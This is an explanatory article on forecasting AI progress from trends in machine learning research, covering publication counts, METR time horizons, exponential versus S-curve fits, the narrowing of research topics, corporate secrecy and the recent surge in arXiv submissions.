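# Using trends in machine learning research to forecast AI progress

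## What is a research trend, and what can it be used to forecast?

A research trend is a measured change over time in the amount of published research, the topics and methods it covers, or the results it reports. Forecasters use trends in artificial intelligence (AI) research to estimate, usually one to five years ahead, what researchers will study, what AI systems will be able to do and how people will use them. The practice draws on technology forecasting and bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and authorship.

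Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted 757 papers on diffusion models at five leading AI conferences in 2023, 1,696 in 2024 and 2,101 in 2025. A forecaster who had only the first two figures and assumed the same growth rate would have predicted about 3,800 papers for 2025. The count grew by 24% that year, but the conferences as a whole grew faster, so the share of papers on diffusion models fell from 11.8% to 10.6%.

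Interest in the technology apparently didn't fade as the research topic lost ground to other topics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of statistics on the field, covers downloads of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a public repository. Image generators, many of them diffusion models, made up 11% of those downloads in 2022 and 26% in 2025, though downloads are only a rough measure of use.

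### Three kinds of trend, three things to forecast

A volume trend is a change in the number of papers. A content trend is a change in what the papers are about, such as the rise of diffusion models. A results trend is a change in the test scores that researchers report. These trends can move in different directions. *Measuring AI Development* (Clark, Miller and Gelles, 2021) tracked both papers and scores for re-identification, the task of recognising the same person or vehicle on different surveillance cameras. Papers on the task grew by an average of 40% a year between 2010 and 2020, but levelled off at the end of that period. Meanwhile, the best score on a hard test had nearly doubled since 2018. Someone who only counted papers would have thought progress was slowing, even though the systems were getting much better at tracking people.

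Forecasting targets also differ. A forecaster may want to know what researchers will study, what systems will be able to do (their capability), or how widely people and organisations will regularly employ them (their use). Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, attribute much of the apparent disagreement about AI's future to confusion between targets. In their example, a computer scientist expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. They also cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, but full automation also requires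 employers to put the machines to work.

There are nine possible pairings of trend and target, and some are sounder than others. Predicting next year's topics from this year's topic counts involves only one kind of data, whereas using the number of papers to predict AI use depends on assumptions about every step from research funding to people's habits at work.

### What the papers are about

Most of the papers concern machine learning, in which a program works out the rules for a task from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The program is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on. Training the network means repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how wrong its output is and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Deep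 learning is machine learning that uses networks with many layers and large amounts of data. A language model is a deep network that has learned to predict the next fragment of a text. With further training, it can answer questions and write software.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The re-identification benchmark, for instance, has 180 hours of video from fifteen cameras and scores systems on how accurately they find the same person again. Such benchmarks have a maximum score, so they stop being informative once the leading systems come close to it, which is called saturation.

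The time horizon is a measure with no built-in maximum. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The research organisation METR tests systems on software tasks for which it has estimated that length, and updates its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as new systems appear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of March 2023, at 4 minutes.

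### From funding to use

Researchers use funding to produce papers that describe methods. Developers build some of those methods into models, companies build the models into products, and people use the products or ignore them. A forecast that uses a trend at one stage to predict a later stage needs an assumption about each step in between.

- Between funding and papers, the forecaster assumes that more money and more researchers yield more findings, and not just more publications.
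- Between papers and methods, the assumption is that a topic grows because the method works and will go on being the best one available. Neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 papers at the main computer-vision conference in 2023 and then declined. Khanbayov and Kurban think that some of the effort moved to diffusion models.
- Between methods and models, the forecaster assumes that the developers of leading systems take up what others publish, and that they can get the compute to do so. These are largely different groups of people. By Stanford HAI's count, academics wrote 68% of AI papers in 2024, while companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025.
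- Between models and products, the assumption is that a system with good scores is good for something. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes this directly: Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides, points to a big gap between models and products and argues that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful.
- Between products and use, everything depends on how fast people change what they do. Sarma and colleagues give both extremes. American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

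The chain also feeds back into research, since product revenue funds more research and AI systems now do part of it. Leaving this feedback out of a forecast could matter a great deal if AI's share of the research keeps growing.

### Doubling times and S-shaped curves

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is the time between any two measurements, multiplied by the logarithm of 2 and divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the later measurement to the earlier one. By Stanford HAI's count, AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, a factor of 2.53 in eleven years. The doubling time is therefore 11 × 0.693 / 0.928, or 8.2 years.

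The same calculation for capability gives a very different growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* treats this figure as rough because the task set contains few very long tasks. It is 180 times GPT-4's 4 minutes, reached 1,059 days later, which works out to seven and a half doublings of about 141 days each. METR fits a line through many systems instead of using two endpoints, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 197 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019. There is no sensible way to convert a growth rate for papers into a growth rate for capability.

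Nothing doubles forever. Growth that speeds up, passes a turning point and then levels off follows an S-shaped curve. The standard version is the logistic function, f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t₀ is the turning point, at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator has little effect, so the function is close to L × e^(k(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 1% higher. At 10% of the ceiling the gap is 11%, which noisy data would easily hide. The difference becomes hard to miss only at the turning point, where the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve.

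AI forecasts already face this problem. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for fifteen leading models and got a turning point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR rejects logistic fits, arguing that the data show no slowdown and that small differences on the left side of such a curve produce very different ceilings.

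So far the evidence favors METR. If the turning point came in June 2025, the ceiling is twice that month's level. GPT-5, released two months later, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released within days of the paper, far exceeded that. However, Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and did not offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also built a more elaborate model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. Its projections stay close to METR's until about July 2026 and only then flatten. That flattening will be hard to test, because by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

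### When research is a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before the thing a forecaster wants to predict. For example, the number of building permits tends to change before the number of finished houses. Finding research that preceded a famous product is weak evidence that such research predicts products, because plenty of other research was not followed by one. To test an indicator fairly, a forecaster decides what counts as a warning before anyone knows the outcomes, applies that rule to every case, and compares its hit rate with the base rate, which is how often the event happens anyway.

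Khanbayov and Kurban ran such a test. They used data up to 2021 to set thresholds for growth, novelty and spread across conferences, applied them to 223 topics as of 2022, and then checked which topics' annual paper counts had at least tripled by 2025. The rule flagged 71 topics, including 19 of the 30 that tripled. Its hit rate was 27%, twice the base rate of 13.5%, but nearly three quarters of the topics it flagged were false alarms. One of these was federated learning, a way of training a shared model on many devices without pooling their data, whose annual paper count peaked at two and a half times its 2022 level.

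The test's result still depends partly on the field's overall growth, although Khanbayov and Kurban argue that a relative threshold (three times the starting count) makes it independent. Total papers at the five conferences grew from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would have more than doubled its paper count. Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, avoid this problem by measuring each research community's share of all publications.

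This is evidence that research papers predict later papers, but whether they also predict AI capability or use needs a separate test. Sarma and colleagues' leading indicators for rapid advances in AI are time horizons, scores on privately held benchmarks, researchers' reports of how much AI helps them and, above all, how much AI systems speed up AI research. None of these is a count of papers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the home institution of Clark and colleagues, also presents their work on re-identification as a way to measure AI development and explicitly not as an attempt to forecast it.

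### How far ahead

Government agencies have long wanted such forecasts. Klavans and colleagues trace US efforts from TRACES, a National Science Foundation programme of the 1960s, through a military research programme of the 1990s to FUSE, which the intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2017. The earlier efforts worked case by case, while FUSE aimed to use papers and patents to generate warnings automatically, two to five years ahead. Stanford's AI Index has tracked the AI field since 2017.

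Forecasts have usually looked only a few years ahead. Klavans and colleagues forecast three years ahead, and Khanbayov and Kurban found one to three years between a topic's first appearance at scale and its surge. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why longer forecasts are less accurate. They model progress on a logarithmic scale as a constant average step plus a random shock each year. The shocks accumulate, so when forecasting τ years ahead, they add a term proportional to τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster also estimates the average step from only m past years, and the error in that estimate recurs every future year, which adds a term proportional to τ²/m. With ten years of data, the typical error five years out is about 2.6 times the error one year out. Because the scale is logarithmic, these errors multiply the forecast instead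 of adding to it.

Misjudging a trend can by itself cause a large forecasting error. Forecasts based on METR's two doubling times, 131 and 197 days, differ by a factor of about 1.9 after one year, 7 after three years, and 25 after five.

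## How fast has AI research grown, and how did deep learning come to dominate it?

By Stanford HAI's count, AI publications grew by an average of 8.8% a year between 2013 and 2024. They grew by 6.3% in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer science publications. Other counts show growth of 30% or 44% a year because they cover different sets of papers, so a forecaster who extrapolates any of these counts needs to know which papers it includes.

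### How a count is made

Stanford HAI counts AI papers using OpenAlex, an open catalogue of more than 260 million research publications, and includes only papers in English. OpenAlex uses a model to sort papers into about 4,500 topics by title, abstract, journal and citations, and Stanford HAI includes only those that fall under computer science. The count can therefore miss a paper on reading X-rays with a neural network if OpenAlex files it under medicine.

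The counter then needs a rule for which papers are about AI. Stanford HAI relies on the Computer Science Ontology, a machine-built map of about 15,000 research topics, 2,369 of them in AI. A program called the CSO Classifier compares each title and abstract with this map in three steps:

1. It looks for exact mentions of the topics.
2. It looks for related wording with the help of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together.
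3. It merges the results, removes topics that don't fit and adds the broader topics above the ones it found.

The January 2025 version of the map added more than 150 AI topics, so editions of the AI Index that use different versions may not be strictly comparable.

The same work can be counted more than once because it often appears first as a preprint (a paper made public before peer review), then at a conference and sometimes again in a journal. Stanford HAI dates each paper by its latest version, so a 2022 preprint that a journal publishes in 2024 counts towards 2024. To determine whether a paper belongs to a conference or a journal, it also matches its records with DBLP, a curated catalogue of computer science publications, first by the publisher's identifier and then by title and year.

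Authors often file a paper under several categories on arXiv, the server that carries most AI preprints, so adding up the categories counts some papers more than once. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) started from four arXiv categories whose totals add up to about 139,000 papers. The categories held just under 89,000 distinct papers, so the sum is 56% too high.

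Finally, publication records are late and incomplete. The 2026 edition of the AI Index stops at 2024, so it misses the surge in arXiv submissions in 2025 and 2026. The share of papers with no known country jumped to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's coverage. The American share of papers fell by 3 percentage points, and some of that fall may reflect the change in coverage rather than a change in American research. The slowdown in growth to 6.3% in 2024, from about 9% a year over the previous decade, could also be partly an artefact of incomplete records.

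The published figures also need checking. According to the text of the AI Index, journals published 62.8% of AI papers in 2024. But the journal share is about 47% based on the counts in its chart, which include 124,000 papers from journals and about 62,000 each from conferences and preprint servers.

### Why the growth rates differ

In 2022 the reported doubling time for monthly papers in the same four arXiv categories was about 23 months, which is growth of about 44% a year. At this rate the number of papers would grow 37-fold in ten years, compared with 2.3-fold at Stanford HAI's average rate.

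The number of AI papers on arXiv has probably grown faster than Stanford HAI's count mainly because arXiv started almost empty. Klinger and colleagues found that 94% of the AI papers on arXiv dated from after 2012. Stanford HAI's series already contained 102,000 papers in 2013, many of them on older subjects and in venues whose authors rarely posted preprints. The arXiv count is the total number of papers multiplied by the share posted there. If the total grows by 8.8% a year and the arXiv count by 44%, the share has to grow by 32% a year. At that rate, an illustrative starting share of 5% would reach 80% after ten years. Soon after that, nearly everyone would be posting, and the arXiv count could grow no faster than the field.

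ArXiv counts may also overstate growth for other reasons. Researchers who once described their work as statistics or signal processing may now file it under machine learning, and authors may list more categories per paper than they used to. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, a 2025 survey of the literature on language models, warns that counts from a single archive can be biased towards certain topics. Klinger and colleagues defend using arXiv because most papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, also appear there. That overlap is good evidence that arXiv reflects what leading researchers work on, but weaker evidence that it shows how fast the whole field is growing.

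Counts from a list of venues can miss most of the field, and they depend on how many papers the organisers accept. Khanbayov and Kurban's five leading conferences grew from 2,445 papers in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, or 29.9% a year, which is a doubling time of 2.7 years. But their 14,399 papers in 2024 equal less than 6% of the 258,000 that Stanford HAI counted for that year. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, used a much wider list of 41 conferences and 139 journals. Between 1990 and 2021, annual journal papers in their collection grew 18-fold and conference papers 8-fold, or about 10% and 7% a year, which is close to Stanford HAI's rate.

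A doubling time of seven to ten years is a better guide to the growth of the worldwide research effort than one of 23 months. The faster-growing series are more useful for seeing where the most visible part of the field is heading.

### From expert systems to language models

Early AI researchers mostly used symbolic methods, in which people write down facts and rules and a program draws logical conclusions from them. In the 1980s these methods led to expert systems, programs that contained specialists' knowledge and rules of thumb. Statistical learning instead finds patterns in data. A support vector machine, for example, finds the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin.

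In Zhou and colleagues' collection, the multilayer perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's deep neural networks, was the largest topic of the early 1990s but gradually lost its lead. Deep neural networks and convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image, rose quickly from about 2012. A forecaster who extrapolated topic counts in 2005 would have expected neural networks to keep losing ground.

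Klinger and colleagues explain deep learning's delayed success with what the researcher Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds partly because suitable hardware happens to exist. Researchers had worked out many of the main ideas of deep learning between the 1950s and the 1980s, but they lacked the data and computing power to use them at scale. Graphics processors, developed for video games, turned out to suit the calculations well. The early successes then attracted investment, which paid for more data and computing infrastructure.

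Klinger and colleagues tracked the shift on arXiv by assigning each topic to the category where it was most common and following the categories' shares over time. Computer vision and language grew, while topics from the "artificial intelligence" category, which are largely symbolic, shrank. Statistical machine learning declined from the mid-2010s. The category for neural and evolutionary computing also declined during the neural network boom, so using it to measure interest in neural networks would have wrongly shown a fall. Klinger and colleagues suggest that it declined because researchers developed many deep learning techniques in vision and language and filed them under those categories.

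In *Bibliometric Mining of Research Trends in Machine Learning*, Lundberg, Boldt and colleagues (2024) collected 398,782 documents from 2013 to 2022 from Scopus, a commercial database of publications. Four experts used existing classifications and a keyword program to define 26 research directions, rather than using arXiv's categories. Lundberg and colleagues found that applications and algorithms were the largest directions, while convolutional networks grew fastest and had the most citations per paper. Their definition of machine learning was much narrower than that of Stanford HAI, which counted 195,890 machine learning papers in 2024 alone, about half their ten-year total.

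Language models became the next big topic after 2022, although convolutional networks would have been a natural choice for a forecaster that year. Most language models use the transformer, a type of network introduced in 2017 that learns how strongly each part of its input should influence every other part. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. These papers rose from under 4% of all papers at the five conferences in 2022 to 19% in 2025.

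Older topics didn't necessarily shrink as research on large language models grew. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022, while papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect a change in labelling, since a translation researcher who builds on a language model can now choose either label.

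Stanford HAI's topic counts for 2024 give a broader picture:

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Share of AI papers | Share of topic labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 76% | 37% |
| Computer vision | 118,490 | 46% | 22% |
| Pattern recognition | 59,050 | 23% | 11% |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 21% | 10% |
| Generative AI | 34,210 | 13% | 6% |
| Knowledge-based systems | 20,590 | 8% | 4% |
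| Evolutionary computation | 17,460 | 7% | 3% |
| Multi-agent systems | 13,970 | 5% | 3% |
| Logic and reasoning | 11,500 | 4% | 2% |
| Robotics | 5,010 | 2% | 1% |

About three quarters of AI papers carry the machine learning label. Stanford HAI's text gives machine learning 37%, but that is its share of all the labels in the table, and papers have about two labels on average. Generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images or other content, already has more papers than knowledge-based systems and logic combined. Researchers still publish tens of thousands of papers a year on the older approaches, whose decline is mainly in share.

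### Deep learning in other sciences

Deep learning has also spread well beyond computer science. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) tracked the fraction of deep learning papers in each research area that databases also classify as computer science. If that fraction falls while the number of papers grows, scientists in the area are presumably doing more of the work themselves. In the social sciences, the fraction climbed to 40% around 2010 and then dropped sharply, while in the life sciences it did not increase. The study concludes that deep learning is moving from computer science into the fields that apply it.

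Deep learning began to spread through the natural sciences around the time AI research turned to it. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, a 2026 study of natural-science papers, identified 4,656 that used deep learning among 6,956 candidates. The earliest was from 2009, and steady yearly growth began in 2012. Biochemistry, genetics and molecular biology had the most, with 2,015 papers.

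Looser measures give much larger numbers. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an essay on AI and scientific discovery, reports that the *Nature* family of journals published over 16,000 papers mentioning AI in 2025, more than seventy times as many as in 2015. That is growth of about 53% a year, but a paper can mention AI without using it, and some of these papers are about AI's effects. Keyword searches can also count papers that don't use AI. For example, Stanford HAI counts AI papers in the natural sciences by searching for seven terms, including "neural network", which neuroscientists also use for networks of real neurons.

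*Oil & Water?* (2024) examined whether AI work mixes with the rest of a field. It analyzed about 80 million papers in 20 fields and found that AI-related work grew rapidly in all of them. As AI spread through a field, however, the field's AI papers became more similar to AI papers in computer science and less similar to its other research. A rising number of AI papers in biology might therefore come from a fairly separate group of specialists, so it is not a good measure of how quickly ordinary biologists are changing their methods.

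### Has AI research narrowed?

Whether AI research has narrowed depends on how one measures variety. Klinger and colleagues used a program to find groups of words that often occur together in abstracts, treated each group as a topic, and calculated each topic's share of the research. They then applied three kinds of measure of variety.

Balance measures how evenly the research is spread over the topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher sum means more concentration. Four topics with 25% each give 0.25, while one topic with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. The Rao-Stirling index also accounts for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between the topics, then adds up the results (Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ). Topics that rarely appear in the same paper are far apart. Weitzman's measure uses only the distances,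 so a tiny but unusual topic can add as much variety as a large one.

Variety rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017, as measured by both balance and the Rao-Stirling index. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and levelled off sooner in most versions. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI papers, a different topic model, and equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though some versions showed a decline at the end. Most of their results therefore suggest that AI research stopped becoming more varied, rather than that it narrowed. Over the same period the number of papers grew so fast that 60% of the AI papers in their collection came from after 2018.

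Zhou and colleagues found a clearer and earlier turn towards concentration. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics are the same size and approaches 1 if a single topic takes up nearly the whole field. Across their 150 topics, it fell until about 2012 and then rose. They present this as consistent with earlier evidence of narrowing, but the two studies disagree about 2012 to 2017, when Klinger and colleagues saw variety increase. The most likely explanation is again that Klinger and colleagues relied on arXiv. As researchers from more areas began posting there, its range of topics would have widened even if the field's did not. Sampling equal numbers of papers per year doesn't correct for this, because each year's sample still reflects who was posting that year. Zhou and colleagues' list of conferences and journals is less exposed to this problem, so their date for the turn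 is probably more accurate.

Text-based methods can also mislead. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measured variety by how much the word distributions of pairs of papers differ. Variety appeared to fall in the health and life sciences, especially after 2022, but much of the similarity came from standard phrases and formats. Removing 105 such phrases made the trend nearly as flat as those in physics and mathematics. The study describes computer science as a field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

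Klinger and colleagues tried to filter out stock phrases by dropping the 193 of their 750 topics that appeared in more than 10% of the papers. Most of these topics were generic academic wording, but the rule could also remove the vocabulary of a method that nearly everyone uses. In that case, their results would understate how concentrated the research is.

Companies may contribute to the narrowing of AI research. They accounted for around 10% of organisations' participation in AI papers on arXiv, ten times their share in other subjects. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and found that the company papers were less varied on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing infrastructure, and did relatively little research on health, ethics and methods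 outside deep learning.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Companies' research again tended to be narrower after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for the number of papers, but several of the estimates are smaller than their standard errors. The narrowest organisations also included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon alongside Google and Microsoft. Perhaps the leading companies and universities work on the same topics.

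### What concentration means for a forecast

A field that relies on one family of methods is easier to forecast as long as those methods keep improving. Researchers share software, chips and training techniques, so an advance in language processing can quickly help in vision. Money and talent go to methods that already work. Progress then depends on how one approach develops, and a curve fitted to past results can stay accurate for years.

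But such a curve rests on less independent evidence than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster tracks n areas of AI whose yearly surprises are equally large and have a correlation of ρ between any two areas. The average of the n areas is then only as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, five areas are as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Steady gains in vision, language and programming could therefore amount to little more than a single observation that deep learning is still improving.

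A stall in deep learning would therefore also affect many areas at once. Klinger and colleagues argue for variety partly because a field with few alternatives has little to switch to if the dominant design runs into trouble. They add that new methods often combine old ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with traditional tree search. Researchers who might develop the next combination have strong incentives to work on the dominant method instead, even if everyone would benefit from more variety.

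The danger has not materialised so far. When Klinger and colleagues wrote, critics were already pointing to deep learning's poor performance outside its training data and its heavy use of computing power, but the time horizons that METR measures have kept growing since then. "Deep learning" is also a broad label. It covers both convolutional networks and the transformers that the field later moved to, and it could well cover whatever replaces transformers.

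Paper counts probably would not help much in predicting a stall, since topics can keep growing on momentum, and the multilayer perceptron's long decline did not indicate what came later. A sensible forecaster would keep the central estimate for the next year or two close to the trend, but allow for a much wider range of outcomes by year five, including a slowdown across most areas of AI at once.

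## What do published papers leave out, and what inflates their number?

The number of papers on a subject is N = R × s × k, where R is the amount of research people do, s is the share of it they publish, and k is the number of papers per unit of published research. A forecaster usually wants to know R but can only count N. If s and k stay constant, N grows exactly as fast as R, even in a field that publishes very little of its research. In AI, neither has stayed constant. Leading companies seem to publish a smaller share of their work than they used to, and AI tools have made papers much quicker to write.

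### What companies keep to themselves

By Stanford HAI's count, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%), while universities working alone produced one. Yet companies accounted for only 6 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 in 2022.

The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Stanford HAI counts only six company papers among the top 100 of 2024, yet it also credits Google with seven and Microsoft with five. The six are presumably papers that companies wrote without outside partners, since Stanford HAI puts collaborations with universities in a separate category. Part of the fall may be due to companies writing more of their best-known papers with academics.

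The omissions are clearer for the models themselves. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code and only 4 with open-source training code, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters (adjustable weights), the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford University (2025) reports that AI companies' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell significantly from the year before, to 40 out of 100.

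Missing data can create a false trend. The leading developers have stopped reporting the size of their models, and reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. This makes it look as if models stopped growing, but training compute, which outsiders can estimate without the developer's help, kept rising over the same years.

Judging by their hiring, companies were publishing a shrinking share of their research well before ChatGPT. Page and Heston (2020), in *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing*, compared AI publications at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft with their job postings for researchers with machine learning skills. Between 2013 and 2019, annual publications stayed roughly flat, while postings rose more than sevenfold. If the amount of research grew in proportion to postings, the number of papers per unit of research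 (s × k in the formula) fell to less than a seventh of its earlier level.

That assumption is shaky. Page and Heston checked it by comparing twenty companies at a single date. Companies with more postings also had more researchers, but this doesn't show that postings and research grow at the same rate within a company. Sevenfold growth over six years is 38% a year, but the number of machine learning researchers at the five companies grew by 27% in the one year for which Page and Heston had figures. Secrecy also isn't the only possible explanation. Each paper may have taken more work, or more of the researchers may have worked on things that don't lead to papers. Page and Heston leave the cause open.

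Later reports give more direct evidence of secrecy. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that the commercial race after ChatGPT led the top AI companies to ask employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported tighter publishing rules at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, citing seven current and former scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) mentions stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. An extract on the news site Slashdot adds a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and quotes a researcher who could not imagine DeepMind publishing the 2017 transformer paper today. In June 2026 The Information, a technology news site, described a wider move by the leading AI companies to share less of their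 research.

If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimates, they grow 2.6-fold during a six-month embargo, so a paper released afterward describes methods from a noticeably weaker generation of systems. Embargoed work does eventually appear, but a company may never publish unflattering results. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models. If they are right, a forecaster who relies on published scores would overestimate those models.

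Large companies still publish a lot of research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Google and Microsoft had more of these papers than any other institution, ahead of Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford. Companies wrote 1,425 of about 6,500 papers, or 22%, nearly twice the 11.5% that Stanford HAI gives for industry's share of all AI papers in 2024. But companies choose what to publish, and they are most likely to leave out the methods that give them an advantage over competitors, which are the methods a capability forecaster would most like to know about.

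### The surge on arXiv

While companies hold back some of the most important work, arXiv is receiving more papers than its volunteer moderators can handle. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and nearly doubled again over the next two, so annual growth rose from just under 10% to 40%.

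A forecast now depends heavily on which period its growth rate comes from. Monthly submissions would reach about 64,000 in September 2031 at the older rate and about 218,000 at the newer one.

Submissions to cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, grew more than sixfold in the same two years, according to pracheeac, who blogs about open science. That is a doubling time of about nine months. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, but this seems inconsistent with arXiv's totals. If computer science had made up even a third of submissions in 2024, sixfold growth would have made its submissions alone exceed arXiv's total for 2026. Relabelling may again explain some of the growth in cs.AI.

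The surge extends beyond research on AI. The blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…* reports that January submissions to hep-th, arXiv's category for theoretical high-energy physics, stayed between 531 and 659 from 2022 to 2025, then jumped to 1,137 in 2026. These counts come from quick searches, and they would overstate the rise if the search dated papers by their latest version, because older papers would then be counted in the month they were last revised. If the jump is real, growing interest in AI as a subject can hardly explain it, but faster writing or faster research could.

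ArXiv has responded with new rules. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. References to papers that don't exist would count as proof, for example, as would a language model's instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two papers in a calendar month and have at most three active submissions at once. Boboris describes these limits as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

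Such rules can lower the count even if people do just as much research. For example, the 2026 figures leave out many review papers that arXiv would have accepted in 2024, so like-for-like growth in computer science was presumably even faster than the published growth.

The cap has not reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions for October, 4.4% more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and one month is too short to judge the policy. The cap is also easy to avoid because it applies to whoever submits a paper, not to the co-authors. The blogger telescoper (2026), who writes about the universe, expects large collaborations to have different members submit. pracheeac points out that a paper mill (a business that mass-produces papers)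 can do the same.

### Junk, slices or faster research?

If arXiv had kept growing at its pre-2024 rate, it would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. It received nearly 16,000 more than that. The earlier trend doesn't explain these extra papers, and a forecaster has to decide how much research they represent.

ArXiv's staff and moderators see many poor papers, and Gault quotes their complaints about "thin papers of narrow scope" and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors who submit large numbers of low-quality papers. These accounts are good evidence of how moderators spend their time, but weaker evidence of where the growth comes from. If a few prolific submitters accounted for most of the extra papers, a limit of two submissions a month should have cut the October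 total sharply, but it didn't. Either most of the growth comes from people who submit only a paper or two a month, or prolific groups quickly learned to take turns submitting, which is easy for papers with several authors.

Some of the extra papers each report only part of a single study. Researchers call these salami papers. The research can be real, but three thin papers count three times as much as one thick paper with the same results, so k rises in the formula while R stays the same. The cap gives authors a reason to combine their results again, so if it works, the number of papers could fall without any fall in research.

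Researchers may also really be getting more done. According to pracheeac, someone with AI agents running analyses overnight can get from one question to the next in days instead of months, and small papers let others build on the results sooner. Submissions had already doubled between 2016 and 2024, pracheeac notes, before anyone worried about agents writing papers. But that doubling took nearly eight years, so it doesn't explain why submissions later doubled in two years.

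Acknowledgements in papers give a rough idea of what authors use AI for. The research group Epoch AI found that 25% of arXiv's mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Epoch AI's page of recent findings, *Our latest work*, reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models.

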